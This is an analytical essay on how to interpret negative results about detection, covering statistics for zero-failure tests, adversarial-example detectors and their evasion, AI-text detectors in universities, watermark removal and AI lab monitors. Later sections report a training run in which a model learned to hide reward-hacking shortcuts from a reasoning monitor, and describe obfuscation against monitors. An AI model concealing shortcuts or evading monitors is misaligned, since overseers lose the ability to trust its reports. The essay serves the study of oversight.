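Many negative results are a count of zero. A company tests a model 300 times and sees no deception, or a surgeon performs 300 operations without a serious complication. The rule of three estimates the highest plausible true rate, at 95% confidence, by dividing 3 by the number of trials. Zero cases in 300 trials is therefore compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to doctors who see reports of zero complications.

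The rule comes from the chance of seeing no cases in n independent trials, which is (1 − p)ⁿ if the true rate is p. The upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. For large n, that value is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With fewer than about 30 trials, it is better to solve (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 exactly.

| Trials without a single case | Highest rate still plausible |
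|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 520 | 0.57% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

The first row describes a common way of testing language models. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) tested each pair of prompt and model three times and found no failures in 81.7% of the pairs. Any one of those pairs could still have a high failure rate, because a model that fails on a prompt one time in five will pass three tries in a row about half the time.

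The limit is correct only under three conditions. First, each trial must reveal the problem if it occurs. If a judge notices only half of a model's deceptive answers, the deception rate could still be as high as 2% after 300 trials with no reported cases.

Second, the trials must be independent. Test prompts often come in families that vary a single template, and a model that handles one member of a family safely will probably handle the others safely too. Kaur estimates that with ten prompts per family and a correlation of 0.1 within families, 520 prompts carry about as much information as 274 independent ones, which roughly doubles the plausible rate.

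Third, the trials must resemble real use. Kaur compared two sets of test prompts with 9,089 real requests to chatbots and found that the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real requests. Those requests came from ordinary users, so the test prompts may be closer to what attackers write. But a test that finds nothing cannot set an upper limit on the rate of harm in real use without some assumption that connects the two.

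The rule also ignores what was known before the test. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) argue in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that using such upper limits out of caution may backfire when later calculations rely on them. For example, a developer who has tested a small update only 30 times, without a failure, would have to treat its failure rate as 10%, even if the almost identical previous version failed once in 10,000 uses. That could divert attention from a system with a known failure rate of 5%. Bayes' rule can instead combine earlier knowledge with the new data, though the answer then depends on how well the earlier knowledge applies.

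Whether a clean result is strong evidence depends on how rare the problem is. Suppose a model's harm rate is equally likely to be 1% or 0.5%, and it responds safely to all 520 prompts. By Kaur's formula, the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to 7%. If the two possible rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, it falls only to 44%. In the first case, even a result with one harmful response would lower the probability of the higher rate to about 13%, because a 1% rate would be expected to produce about five harmful responses.

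### How to check a proof

A proof settles only the problem it defines. A reader who can't check the mathematics can still check whether that problem matches the practical one.

One can start by checking which population of cases a proof covers. The 2023 theorem about AI text leaves open how much human and machine writing differ. Other proofs use populations constructed for the purpose. Several of these concern adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered, usually very slightly, to make a classifier give a wrong answer. Tramèr (2021) notes in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that two earlier papers proved that no efficient procedure can learn to classify such inputs correctly for certain populations, which Tramèr calls "unnatural". People recognise slightly altered photographs easily, so an efficient method presumably exists for ordinary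 images.

The evidence available to the detector matters just as much. A proof that detection is impossible from single sentences may not hold for whole essays, and a proof about a model's outputs may not hold for a detector that can examine the model's weights.

The strength of an impossibility proof also depends on whether its claim is about the worst case or the average case, and on the order in which it considers detectors and attackers. "Every detector has some attacker who defeats it" is much weaker than "one attacker defeats every detector". If only the first claim holds, a defender may do well by changing detectors often or keeping the choice secret, but neither will help if the second holds.

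Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) study when the first claim implies the second in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*. They prove that for any learnable classification task, if one side has a large enough advantage in computing power, there is either a single attack that fools every weaker defender or a single defence that withstands every weaker attacker. The proof doesn't establish which of the two exists for a given task, so quoting only the part about the attack would misrepresent the theorem as an impossibility result.

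Unproved assumptions also need checking, because a proof that relies on several no longer supports its conclusion if any one of them is false. Gluch and colleagues' result about classification needs no unproved assumptions, but their result about tasks with many acceptable answers assumes that several advanced cryptographic tools exist, including a form of encryption that allows computation on encrypted data.

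The remaining check is whether more data, access or computing power would change the problem. In their second result, Gluch and colleagues construct a task for which no fixed model that a defender publishes can withstand attack, within certain limits on computing power. But a defender can withstand it by doing extra computation after seeing each input, using only about the square root of the computation that training required. A proof about fixed models therefore may not apply to systems that reason before they answer.

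The proof shows only that such a defence is possible for one artificial task. Gluch and colleagues cite Croce and colleagues (2022), who tested defences that do extra computation on each input. None improved on fixed models, and all took more computation to run.

The impossibility theorem in Kaur's paper passes these checks unusually easily, because Kaur states what would overturn it. Suppose testers can run at most 100,000 independent prompts and want to know whether a model's harm rate is p or half of p. If p is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even a test that finds no harm cannot halve the odds that the rate is p. The theorem assumes that testers use a fixed rule for what counts as harm, and a more sensitive rule would raise the rate they measure. It also would not apply to a search that adapts to the model's answers and finds rare failures in far fewer attempts than random prompts would need,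 which Kaur identifies as the finding that would move the limit. Kaur concludes that testers should rely on other evidence for very rare harms instead of asking for larger benchmarks.

### A test case: detectors of adversarial examples

Research on adversarial examples has produced both kinds of negative result, failed detectors and a proof, so the two can be compared. By 2017, researchers had largely failed to build image classifiers that labeled adversarial examples correctly. Some turned to detecting altered images and rejecting them, which seemed easier.

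Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten such detectors from seven papers. They used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. They considered three attackers: one who doesn't know a detector exists, one who knows everything about the detector, and one who knows how it works but has no access to the trained version.

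Six of the ten detectors were much less effective than their developers believed, even against an attacker who didn't know about them. Others did well until the attacker took them into account. One team retrained a classifier with an extra category for altered images, and it caught 98.5% of altered digits from an attacker who ignored this change. When Carlini and Wagner aimed their attack at the retrained classifier, the attack succeeded every time, with alterations only about 10% larger than before.

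To defeat a separate detector, they combined it with the classifier into a single mathematical function, then adjusted the image step by step until the classifier gave the answer they wanted and the detector raised no alarm. No detector withstood an attacker with full knowledge, although some forced the attacker to make larger changes.

The most successful detector ran the classifier many times with random parts switched off and flagged images on which its answers varied. It still caught 60% of the altered images in Carlini and Wagner's first informed attack. If they had stopped there, they might have reported that it was fairly robust. Instead, they found that the function their attack used was hard to optimise, replaced it with one that averaged over many random versions of the classifier, and succeeded 98% of the time. The detector did make attacks harder, and Carlini and Wagner called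 it the only one of the ten that was "not completely broken". On the photographs, the alterations had to be about five times larger, though people still couldn't see them.

A developer who reports that no attack defeated a detector is also reporting a negative result, and it needs the same scrutiny. Many of the original papers used weak attacks, which were unlikely to find a way past the detector even if one existed. By contrast, one successful attack is enough to refute the claim that a detector is secure.

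Carlini and Wagner's results were therefore decisive only for the ten detectors tested. These used a range of approaches, including second neural networks, statistical tests and blurring, which makes a shared accidental flaw less likely. But all ten came from the first wave of research on the problem, and Carlini and Wagner considered randomisation a promising direction.

### Why a reduction tells more than another failure

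Tramèr proved that detecting adversarial examples is nearly as hard as classifying them correctly. The proof is a reduction, which means it shows how to use a solution to one problem to solve another, in this case by turning a reliable detector into a reliable classifier.

Suppose a detector is reliable for alterations of up to 8 units, on any consistent measure of distance between images. This means that it labels the original image correctly and, for any version within 8 units, either gives the correct label or rejects the image. The classifier then works as follows:

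1. It receives an image that differs from the original by at most 4 units.
2. If the detector gives the image a label, the classifier uses that label, which must be correct.
3. If the detector rejects the image, the classifier searches all images within 4 units of it for one that the detector accepts.
4. At least one exists, because the original is within 4 units and the detector accepts it.
5. Any image the search finds is at most 4 + 4 = 8 units from the original, so the detector's label for it is correct.

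The resulting classifier is reliable for alterations half as large. Error-correcting codes have the same property. If a sender repeats every bit three times, the recipient can notice up to two errors in each group but correct only one.

The search in step 3 would take far too long on a real neural network, so nobody would use this classifier. Tramèr uses the reduction to check whether claims about detectors are plausible. One detector reportedly achieved 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against alterations of up to 2.9 units. If that were true, the reduction would produce a classifier with 75% accuracy against alterations of up to 1.45 units, when the best known classifier achieved 30%. The claims for 12 of 14 published detectors implied a classifier better than any that existed, and none of the papers mentioned such a breakthrough. Tramèr concludes that these claims were probably wrong, and other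 researchers had already broken a number of the detectors.

Another detector's developers claimed good results on MNIST for changes of up to 8.9 units. That is more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker could often replace a 3 with a real 8. No detector can reliably catch such a replacement, because the new image is an ordinary 8.

The reduction covers every detector, including those nobody has invented, whereas breaking an eleventh detector would only have added one more failure to Carlini and Wagner's ten. The reduction also turns years of failed attempts to build robust classifiers into evidence that detection is not easy, even though those attempts were not aimed at detection.

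The reduction also shows what would change the conclusion. A second proof by Tramèr shows that a much better classifier could be converted into a detector that works for alterations twice as large as the classifier can handle, though this detector would also be impractically slow. A list of failures doesn't show in a comparable way where a solution might come from.

The reduction does not prove that detection is impossible. Human vision suggests that robust classification is possible, and if it is, so is robust detection. The argument against a particular detector also assumes that unlimited computing power when classifying would not by itself produce a far better classifier. Tramèr considers this likely but not certain. Existing classifiers seem to lack data more than computing power, since on CIFAR-10 they can already learn to correctly classify every altered image in their training set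 but still fail on new ones.

Detectors and classifiers with mathematical guarantees provide some further support. The best such classifier was correct on 39% of CIFAR-10 images for alterations of a certain size. The best such detector achieved 37% for alterations twice as large, which is almost exactly what the reduction predicts.

Like other proofs, the reduction has limited scope. It needs a measure of alteration that behaves like a distance, so it doesn't cover attacks that place a conspicuous patch on part of an image. Gluch and colleagues also note that it doesn't apply to their setting, where attackers can submit any input, both sides have limited computing power, and the defender only has to flag attacks at a different rate from normal inputs. The reduction is therefore weak evidence about detectors of malicious instructions to chatbots, since those attackers don't have to start with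 a harmless message and change it slightly.

### Questions to ask about a negative claim

A reader can begin with two questions about any claim that something cannot be detected:

1. What failed: one detector, every detector that the researchers tried, a class of detectors, or every possible detector?
2. What would have counted as success, and would a weaker signal still have been useful?

If the claim rests on an experiment:

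3. How often did the method find the signal in cases known to contain it? If nobody checked, the failure is weak evidence.
4. Do those known cases resemble the ones that matter?
5. How strong a signal, or how high a rate, does the confidence interval still allow?
6. Could wrong labels have made a good detector look bad?
7. Did the failed methods share a weakness, such as the same training data?

If the claim rests on a proof:

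8. Do the populations in the proof resemble real ones, or did someone construct them to be difficult?
9. What can the detector examine, and could a real investigator examine more?
10. Does one attacker defeat every detector, or does each detector merely have some attacker who defeats it?
11. Which unproved assumptions does the proof need, and how hard have people tried to refute them?
12. How much more data or computing power would make detection possible?

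Two more questions apply to both kinds of claim:

13. Has anyone shown that the problem is about as hard as one that researchers understand better?
14. What discovery would make the claim false, and is anyone looking for it?

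## When should policy rely on detection, and when on other measures?

Whether to act on a detector's flag depends on how likely the flag is to be right and how much harm a mistake would do. The same detector can be good enough for one purpose and far too weak for another. Universities, lawmakers and AI companies have made different decisions about what to do with imperfect detectors, partly because mistakes have different consequences for each.

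### When is a flag worth acting on?

Let p be the chance that a flag is right. Let B be the benefit of acting on a right flag and H the harm of acting on a wrong one, both compared with doing nothing. Acting pays on average only if p × B is greater than (1 − p) × H, which is the same as

p / (1 − p) > H / B.

The left side is the odds that the flag is right. In the earlier example of 10,000 essays, the detector flagged 180 AI essays and 98 human ones, so the odds were about 1.8 to 1. The table gives illustrative ratios that different actions might require, but each institution would have to choose its own.

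| Action | Harm of a wrong action ÷ benefit of a right one | Share of flags that must be right |
|---|---|---|
| Private conversation | 0.5 | 33% |
| Formal investigation | 4 | 80% |
| Failing the essay | 20 | 95% |
| Expulsion | 100 | 99% |

In the example, 65% of the flags were right, which is enough to justify a conversation but nothing else in the table. A better detector would raise that share. In the Chicago study, Pangram's results were compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 0.15%. At that rate, with the other numbers unchanged, the odds that a flag is right would rise to about 12 to 1. About 8% of the flagged students would still be innocent, which is too many to justify failing essays on the flag alone.

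A teacher can get more evidence by asking the student to explain the essay. Suppose 80% of students who handed in an AI essay can't explain it, and 10% of honest students can't explain theirs. A failed explanation then multiplies the odds that the student used AI by eight, from 1.8 to about 15 to 1. This assumes that the flag and the failed explanation are independent evidence. A nervous student working in a second language may be more likely both to be flagged and to struggle in the conversation, and for that student the true odds would be lower.

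Relying on a detector that fails leads to false accusations, and it can also give false reassurance if people drop other safeguards because they see few flags. But it is also a mistake to give up a detector that would have helped. A 15-minute conversation about each of the 10,000 essays would take 2,500 hours. Discussing only the 278 flagged essays would take about 70 hours and would reach 180 of the 200 students who used AI, whereas discussing 278 essays chosen at random would reach about six.

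Evasion can remove most of that advantage. If all 200 students used a humanizer that made the detector miss 96% of their essays, the detector would flag eight of them along with 98 honest students, so the odds that a flagged student was one of the 200 would be about 1 to 12. A university that uses a detector to decide whom to talk to therefore needs to know how many of its students disguise their text, which is hard to find out.

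### Why universities switched detectors off

*AI detectors and the fairness gap*, from the British higher education think tank HEPI, explains why Vanderbilt University switched off Turnitin's AI detector. Vanderbilt had run about 75,000 papers through Turnitin's software in a year, so a false positive rate of 1% implied that the detector could wrongly flag about 750 of them. The university judged the tool too unreliable for assessment.

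The figure of 750 assumes that students wrote all the papers themselves, and we can't settle the question without also estimating the number of correct flags. If AI wrote 10% of the papers and the detector caught 90% of those, it would produce 6,750 correct flags and 675 wrong ones, or odds of 10 to 1. If AI wrote only 0.5%, it would produce about 340 correct flags and 750 wrong ones. Even odds of 10 to 1 are too low for a serious punishment according to the table above, so Vanderbilt had good reason not to treat the scores as proof, although the detector could still have been useful for other purposes.

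Other institutions have used stronger wording. Indiana University's Kelley School of Business does not approve detectors because they are "highly unreliable", according to *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper* (Goldbach, 2026). HEPI's *Catching the wrong students* reports that MIT's Sloan School of Management concluded that detectors don't work and that universities should redesign assessment instead.

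HEPI also cites a study in which a detector gave all 160 genuine student assignments a score of zero. By the rule of three, that result is compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 1.9%, almost twice the rate that worried Vanderbilt. The study is encouraging but too small to justify reversing the university's decision.

### What the regulators concluded

Australia's regulator, the Tertiary Education Quality and Standards Agency (TEQSA), wrote in 2023 that it "appears almost impossible" to detect AI use in assessed work reliably. A non-binding guide that TEQSA commissioned, *Enacting assessment reform in a time of artificial intelligence* (Lodge, Bearman and colleagues, 2025), described detecting AI use with certainty as "all but impossible" and advised universities to invest mainly in redesigning assessment.

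The best detectors improved a great deal between those two documents, but the advice hardly changed because the 2025 guide requires certainty, which no detector that scores finished text can provide. Detectors also remained poor at distinguishing polished drafts from fully generated ones, a distinction many university rules depend on.

England's regulator, the Office for Students, followed in November 2026 with *Making AI work for students*, which presents research it carried out with Advance HE, a higher education charity, between June and September. The report found evidence that detectors "do not consistently and reliably identify AI use" and that universities usually can't establish conclusively whether a student followed their AI policy. It concluded that assessments designed to prevent AI use will often be the most effective. Universities whose assessments fall short could face sanctions,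 according to EconoTimes' *England Regulator Urges Universities to Make AI-Era Grades Reliable* (2026).

The research consisted of conversations with more than 300 students and staff. It is good evidence about the problems universities face, but it did not test any detectors. Its point about policies would hold even if detectors were much better. *Making AI work for students* (Fleming and Harrison-Graves, 2026), a blog post by officers of the two organisations, cites a survey in which 94% of students used generative AI in assessed work. If nearly everyone uses AI for something, a flag can be right about AI use and still be weak evidence of whether the student broke a rule.

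The English regulator's advice is less simple than news coverage made it sound. Times Higher Education's *OfS pushes in-person exams to ‘protect sector’s reputation’* (2026) reports that the regulator urged universities to consider returning to in-person and closed-book exams, but the regulator also accepts assessments that include AI, provided their design still lets students show what they know. Rust (2026), in *Don’t throw the formative baby out with the AI-tainted bathwater*, replies that universities can protect their assessments without scrapping coursework.

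### What does redesign cost?

Lodge and colleagues describe three ways to manage without detectors. A university can permit AI use, set tasks in which students must demonstrate the required skills whether or not they use AI, or supervise students directly. They warn that permitting some AI use in an unsupervised task usually amounts to permitting it for the whole task, because nobody can enforce the limit.

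The University of Bath uses what Fleming and Harrison-Graves call a "two lane model". Every assessment either takes place in a closed environment without AI or assumes that students will use it. This avoids rules about partial use of AI, which depend on detection.

Universities also have to decide how many assessments to secure. Lodge and colleagues compare three approaches:

| Approach | Main advantage | Main cost |
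|---|---|---|
| Secure several assessments spread across a whole degree | Fewer secure assessments, and a better view of how a student develops | Expensive to introduce, needs close coordination, and suits flexible degrees poorly |
| Secure at least one task in every unit | Quick to introduce within existing structures | Heavy supervision and administration, and security depends on dozens of separate tasks |
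| Combine the two | Universities can reform the most important parts first | Students may face inconsistent rules, and some important outcomes may go unchecked |

Money is a serious obstacle to all three. *The perfect storm*, a report on AI and assessment, points out that the approaches universities favour can be among the most expensive, and that budgets are shrinking. McVitty (2026), in *OfS and Advance HE assess the state of the sector for AI*, agrees that relying on detectors is a dead end, but notes that most universities are trying to reform with little money and no clear plan to follow.

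Redesigning assessments can also fail. Jisc (2025), which supports digital technology in British education, describes a study in which AI answered 59 questions across 17 types of assessment. Most types were "generally not robust". The most robust types resembled real work, such as reflecting on one's own practice, but AI could still pass them. A university that replaces essays with unsupervised "authentic" tasks may gain little security for its effort.

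Supervised exams keep AI out only if invigilators notice devices such as AI glasses, so supervision replaces one detection problem with another that is probably easier. Times Higher Education's *‘Checkmate’ looms for traditional tests amid AI glasses epidemic* (2026) reports on a case in New Zealand that an expert called "the tip of the iceberg". Oral exams are harder to cheat in, but Goldbach objects that they favour quick and confident speakers over students who think slowly and write well.

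Goldbach proposes assessing drafts and the writing process as well as the final essay, and claims that a paraphrasing tool can't fake such a record. Goldbach's company sells software for this purpose. The claim is too strong, because a student could retype an AI essay in stages or ask a model for a series of drafts. A record of the process gives a teacher more evidence and makes cheating take longer, but someone still has to judge whether the record is genuine.

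### The case for keeping detectors

Switching off detection software doesn't stop teachers from suspecting students, and their judgement is also a form of detection. In the study that Jisc describes, 43 markers graded almost 1,000 scripts and flagged those they thought AI had written, according to FE Week's *AI can pass almost all level 3 assessments, study finds*. They took superficial answers and answers that missed the question as signs of AI, but weaker students often write that way. Training the markers increased the number of false positives.

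A university that drops software and relies on suspicion could therefore treat students less fairly than before. Wonkhe's *AI policies (and related misconduct policies) across the UK* (2026) covers the misconduct procedures of all 140 British universities and finds that they rely increasingly on declarations, admissions and vivas (oral examinations), with fewer safeguards than student unions might expect. A university can audit a good detector because its error rates are measurable, but auditing hundreds of individual markers would be harder.

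James Thorley of Turnitin, which sells an AI detector, says in *Unis need 'systemic overhaul' to deal with AI use* that the company accepts missing some AI text to keep false positives low. This is the right kind of trade-off for a tool that may lead to punishment, though a vendor's stated aim is not a measurement of its tool's error rate. Because the detector misses some AI text by design, the lack of a flag is not strong evidence that a person wrote the essay.

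Some critics leave room for limited use. HEPI's *Catching the wrong students* asks universities to suspend detectors as primary evidence in misconduct cases until someone has tested them independently. A score could still prompt a conversation. A university could also use a detector to estimate how much AI text its students hand in, without accusing anyone, and spend its limited redesign budget on the courses where the problem is greatest.

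The evidence supports this middle course better than either extreme. Redesigning assessments protects important grades better than detection does, because it still works when students disguise AI text. But redesign will take years, and most universities will keep grading unsupervised work in the meantime. A well-tested detector can help them decide which work to examine, as long as nobody treats its score as proof.

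### Marking AI content at the source

Detection is easier if the developer of an AI model cooperates. The developer can add a label to a file's metadata or embed a watermark in the content. One common text watermark uses a secret key and the preceding words to split the vocabulary in half before each new word, then makes the model slightly favour one half. Someone with the key can repeat the split and count how many words came from the favoured half.

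About 50% of the words in ordinary writing should be ones the watermark favours. If watermarked text contains 60%, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of human texts would catch about 88% of 300-word watermarked passages but only about 37% of 100-word ones. A stronger preference for those words makes the watermark easier to detect but restricts the model's choice of words more.

A watermark is less likely to falsely flag second-language writers than a detector that looks for a machine-like style. The words it favours depend on a secret key, so these writers have no particular reason to use them more often than anyone else. The developer can also calculate the false positive rate fairly well in advance instead of estimating it separately for each group of writers.

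But a watermark only identifies content from developers who use it, and it may not survive someone who wants to remove it. Sadasivan and colleagues had already shown that paraphrasing could defeat one scheme. Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, proved a broader result. They call a watermark strong if an attacker with limited computing power can't remove it without making the content substantially worse. They proved that strong watermarking is impossible under two main assumptions:

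- The attacker can judge whether an altered version is still as good a response to the original request.
- The attacker can alter the content with a reasonable chance of preserving its quality, and repeated alterations can reach a wide range of other good responses.

The attacker doesn't need the secret key or any knowledge of the watermarking scheme, so keeping the scheme secret doesn't avoid the limit. The assumptions are plausible for a short essay or an ordinary picture, but less so for a long technical document that the attacker doesn't understand well enough to judge. The theorem also doesn't rule out weaker watermarks that survive ordinary copying, cropping or light editing. Those may be enough when most people who share AI content aren't trying to hide where it came from.

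Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable form and make it detectable as AI-generated. The methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible". The duty doesn't apply to AI that only assists with standard editing or doesn't substantially alter what the user supplied. Separately, people who publish deepfakes must disclose them.

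The Act set these duties to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving systems already on the market several more months to comply with the marking rule. The following month it published the first draft of a voluntary code of practice on how to comply. The draft stated that no single marking technique is sufficient and recommended combining several, including metadata and invisible watermarks. It also asked providers to offer a free way to check for their marks.

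*Watermarks in the Sand* doesn't undermine Article 50, because the law doesn't demand a mark that nobody can remove. But its theorem affects how people should interpret the marks. Suppose that half of the images on a website are AI-generated, 60% of those carry a readable mark, and no genuine photograph does. Every marked image is then AI-generated, but so are 29% of the unmarked ones. A platform could safely label the marked images as AI-generated, but it would be a mistake to present the rest as authentic.

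Free public checking also lets people test whether they have succeeded in removing a mark. Providers have to weigh this risk against the benefit to journalists and other users who couldn't otherwise check content. For ordinary labelling, the benefit of wide access is probably greater. In rare and serious cases, such as a forged video of a head of state during a crisis, investigators need evidence beyond the presence or absence of a mark.

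### Why AI laboratories run imperfect monitors

Responding to a false alarm can take an AI company little effort. Suppose a monitor checks a million actions by AI agents, of which 100 are harmful. If it catches half of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it raises 50 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones, or about 200 false alarms for each correct one. If an alarm only leads another model or a member of staff to review the action, the monitor is still worthwhile as long as catching one harmful action justifies the effort of reviewing 200 harmless ones.

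The same monitor would be a poor main defence, because 50 harmful actions would get past it. A company that gave its agents wider powers because it had a monitor could end up less safe than before. The company needs other limits on any action that could do serious or irreversible damage.

Anthropic appears to use its monitors in roughly this way. Its interpretability team studies what happens inside models. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team has shifted from trying to explain models completely to work that can improve safety within 6 to 18 months, because a complete explanation has proved difficult while translating internal activity into text has gone better. These translation tools are becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs on its deployed systems, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

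That caution fits the earlier results on lie detection and evaluation awareness. It puts the weak hope for detectors into practice, since nobody treats the absence of alerts from a monitor as proof of safety.

Lindsey also argues against waiting for better tools, because companies now rely heavily on reading what models write while they reason, and this is becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Even a weak monitor can help if it catches cases that another misses. For example, if a monitor that reads written reasoning catches half of harmful actions, and one that reads activations catches 30% of the rest, together they catch 65%.

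The gain shrinks if both monitors miss the same cases, so a company has to test them together on examples of known bad behaviour.

### Policies that destroy a signal

A detector's accuracy also depends on what people do with its results. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for reward hacking (earning a high grade without doing the task as intended) accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well.

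Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on a small training run that was not part of any production model. During training, words about shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that indicated shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

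A rough calculation shows how misleading the reasoning became. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts on a set of tasks at the start, and that the 26% rise applies to their number. It would have mentioned 89 of them and left out 11. By the end it would have taken 126, mentioning 80 and leaving out 46. Despite this rise, a developer who counted only the shortcuts the model mentioned would have seen a fall of about 10%, and one who counted words about shortcuts would have seen a fall of 61%.

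Google also examined a comparable run in which the grader could no longer see the model's reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, which suggests that the penalty on the reasoning caused the decline, rather than training in general. This is one comparison between small runs, so the exact numbers may not carry over to larger models, but the result agrees with earlier research. *Paper highlights March 25*, a digest of safety papers, summarises a 2025 finding that training a model directly against monitors of its reasoning leads to "obfuscation" instead of real alignment.

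Google cites the run as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Under this policy, developers give up an easy way of discouraging bad plans. They can still penalise the shortcut itself when a test of the finished work reveals it, and they can use the reasoning to find and repair training tasks that reward cheating. Such repairs still carry some risk, because a team that keeps changing its training until a monitor stops raising alarms may end up selecting a model whose reasoning the monitor can't read.

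People respond to penalties in similar ways. *The perfect storm* describes students who deliberately add errors to look human and hesitate to declare even AI use that the rules allow. McVitty reports that students are anxious about declaring their own use and suspect that others gain an unfair advantage. An honest declaration is much better evidence than a detector's score, but a university will receive fewer declarations if it uses them to start misconduct cases.

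Marking laws could run into the same problem. Most people have little reason to remove the marks if platforms only label AI images, but many more will try if platforms hide marked content or refuse to pay for it. A mild response can therefore keep a signal useful for longer, and institutions should expect a signal to weaken if they attach a heavy penalty to it.

### Which measures need no detector?

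A measure doesn't need a detector if it works the same way whether or not the hidden property is present. A university that lets everyone use AI and assesses the result doesn't have to know who used it. A news agency can digitally sign its genuine photographs so that readers can verify their source without deciding whether anything else is fake. An AI company can withhold passwords and payment details from an agent, or require a person to approve every irreversible action. Either measure protects the company whether or not the model is honest. Developers can also remove some backdoors without finding them.

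Measures that don't rely on detection, such as withholding access or requiring approval, usually have larger drawbacks because they apply to every agent. Withholding access makes all agents less useful, including the great majority that would have behaved well, and requiring approval slows down every task. The advantage of these measures grows with the harm a missed case would cause. If a single failure would be catastrophic, a detector would have to be almost perfect to replace a limit that holds in every case.

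Detection is more attractive when failures are common, minor and reversible, since people can correct individual mistakes. Many policies should combine firm limits on the most harmful outcomes with detectors that direct attention within those limits.

None of these choices should be permanent, because detectors, evaders and costs all change. The evidence that should prompt a new decision differs from case to case:

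| Current policy | Evidence that should reopen it |
|---|---|
| A university ignores detector scores in misconduct cases | Independent tests show very low false positive rates for every major group of students, and few misses on disguised text |
| A university uses scores to choose whom to talk to | Few conversations confirm the flags, or flags fall mostly on one group of students |
| A university relies on supervised exams | Invigilators repeatedly miss hidden devices, or exam results stop matching the skills that students show elsewhere |
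| A law requires developers to mark AI content | Surveys find that little of the AI content in circulation still carries a readable mark |
| A company treats monitors as a secondary defence | The monitors catch nearly all bad behaviour by realistic test models, including models trained to evade them |
| A company relies on written reasoning | Models mention bad behaviour less often while other tests find just as much of it |

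Universities are best placed to gather their own evidence, because many have archives of essays from before ChatGPT. To show with 95% confidence that a detector's false positive rate is below 0.5%, a university needs about 600 independent human essays, none of which the detector flags. For a limit of 0.1%, it needs about 3,000, and it needs that many from each group of students it wants to check separately. The university should also collect some new essays under supervision, because students' writing may have changed.

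AI companies have no such archive. They can't be sure that any past model was free of the behaviour they are looking for, and each new model may hide it differently. A company that wants to rely more on a monitor therefore has to repeat the tests for every important model. It also has to keep the monitor's results out of training for the next test to be informative.

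## How should negative results be reported?

Many people who choose a policy on detection read only a summary of the research, or just a headline. A misleading summary of a negative result can persuade them to give up a detector that works, or to believe that a problem doesn't exist because nobody has found it. A good summary states what the researchers looked for, how likely they were to find it if it existed, and what would change the conclusion.

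### One theorem, two descriptions

Sadasivan and colleagues changed how they described their 2023 theorem about detecting AI text, although the theorem stayed the same. It sets an upper limit on how well any detector can perform, given how much human and AI writing differ. In a June 2023 revision, they called it an "impossibility result". They cautioned there that detectors would not necessarily become as bad as guessing, but also stated that even the best detector would do only slightly better than guessing against a sufficiently advanced model.

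News coverage was closer to the stronger statement. TechSpot, a technology news site, reported that the problem was "destined to be left unsolved". Mind Matters' *AI and Human Text* (2023), published two months before the revision, criticized one of the paper's assumptions. But it still described the paper as an attempt to prove that telling the two kinds of text apart is "ultimately impossible".

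One of the researchers, Soheil Feizi, encouraged this reading. In The Washington Post's *Detecting AI May Be Impossible. That’s a Big Problem For Teachers*, he advised people to get used to being unable to tell reliably whether AI wrote a document. He also proposed that detectors used on students should have a false positive rate of 0.01%, or one false accusation per 10,000 honest essays, and said that this was currently impossible. To confirm that a detector met this standard, a university would need to test it on about 30,000 honest essays without a single flag. A detector can fall well short of the standard and still be useful, but the headline doesn't mention any standard.

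Other writers made equally broad claims from different evidence. Language Log's *It's impossible to detect LLM-created text* (2023), a post on a linguistics blog, discusses examples of detectors making mistakes. These show only that particular detectors failed, a much weaker claim than the title. Schneier on Security's *Detecting AI-Generated Text* (2023) begins by saying there are "no reliable ways" to distinguish human from AI text, then quotes OpenAI's narrower statement that none of the tools released so far had proven reliable. That statement did not rule out better tools. In December 2025, four months after the Chicago benchmark found a detector that missed under 3% of AI text without flagging any human text, the headline on Tewari's article still suggested that "we'll never come up with a good way" to tell the two apart.

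The 2025 journal version of Sadasivan and colleagues' paper has an added subtitle, "Stress Testing AI Text Detectors Under Various Attacks", and its abstract describes the theorem as part of a "theoretical framework" that connects the best possible AUROC to total variation distance. This wording is less likely to convince readers that detection is hopeless, and it fits the later evidence better, but it is slightly too weak. Someone who reads only the abstract could miss that the theorem sets a limit no detector can exceed. A more accurate summary would be "The difference between human and AI text limits how well any detector can separate them, and nobody knows how small that difference will become."

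### Why "no evidence" misleads

In April 2020, some governments were considering "immunity passports" for people who had recovered from COVID-19. The World Health Organization's scientific brief *“Immunity passports” in the context of COVID-19* (2020) stated that there was "currently no evidence" that people who had recovered and had antibodies were protected from a second infection. There was no evidence because, as the brief also explained (UN News, 2020), no study had yet tested whether these antibodies gave people immunity.

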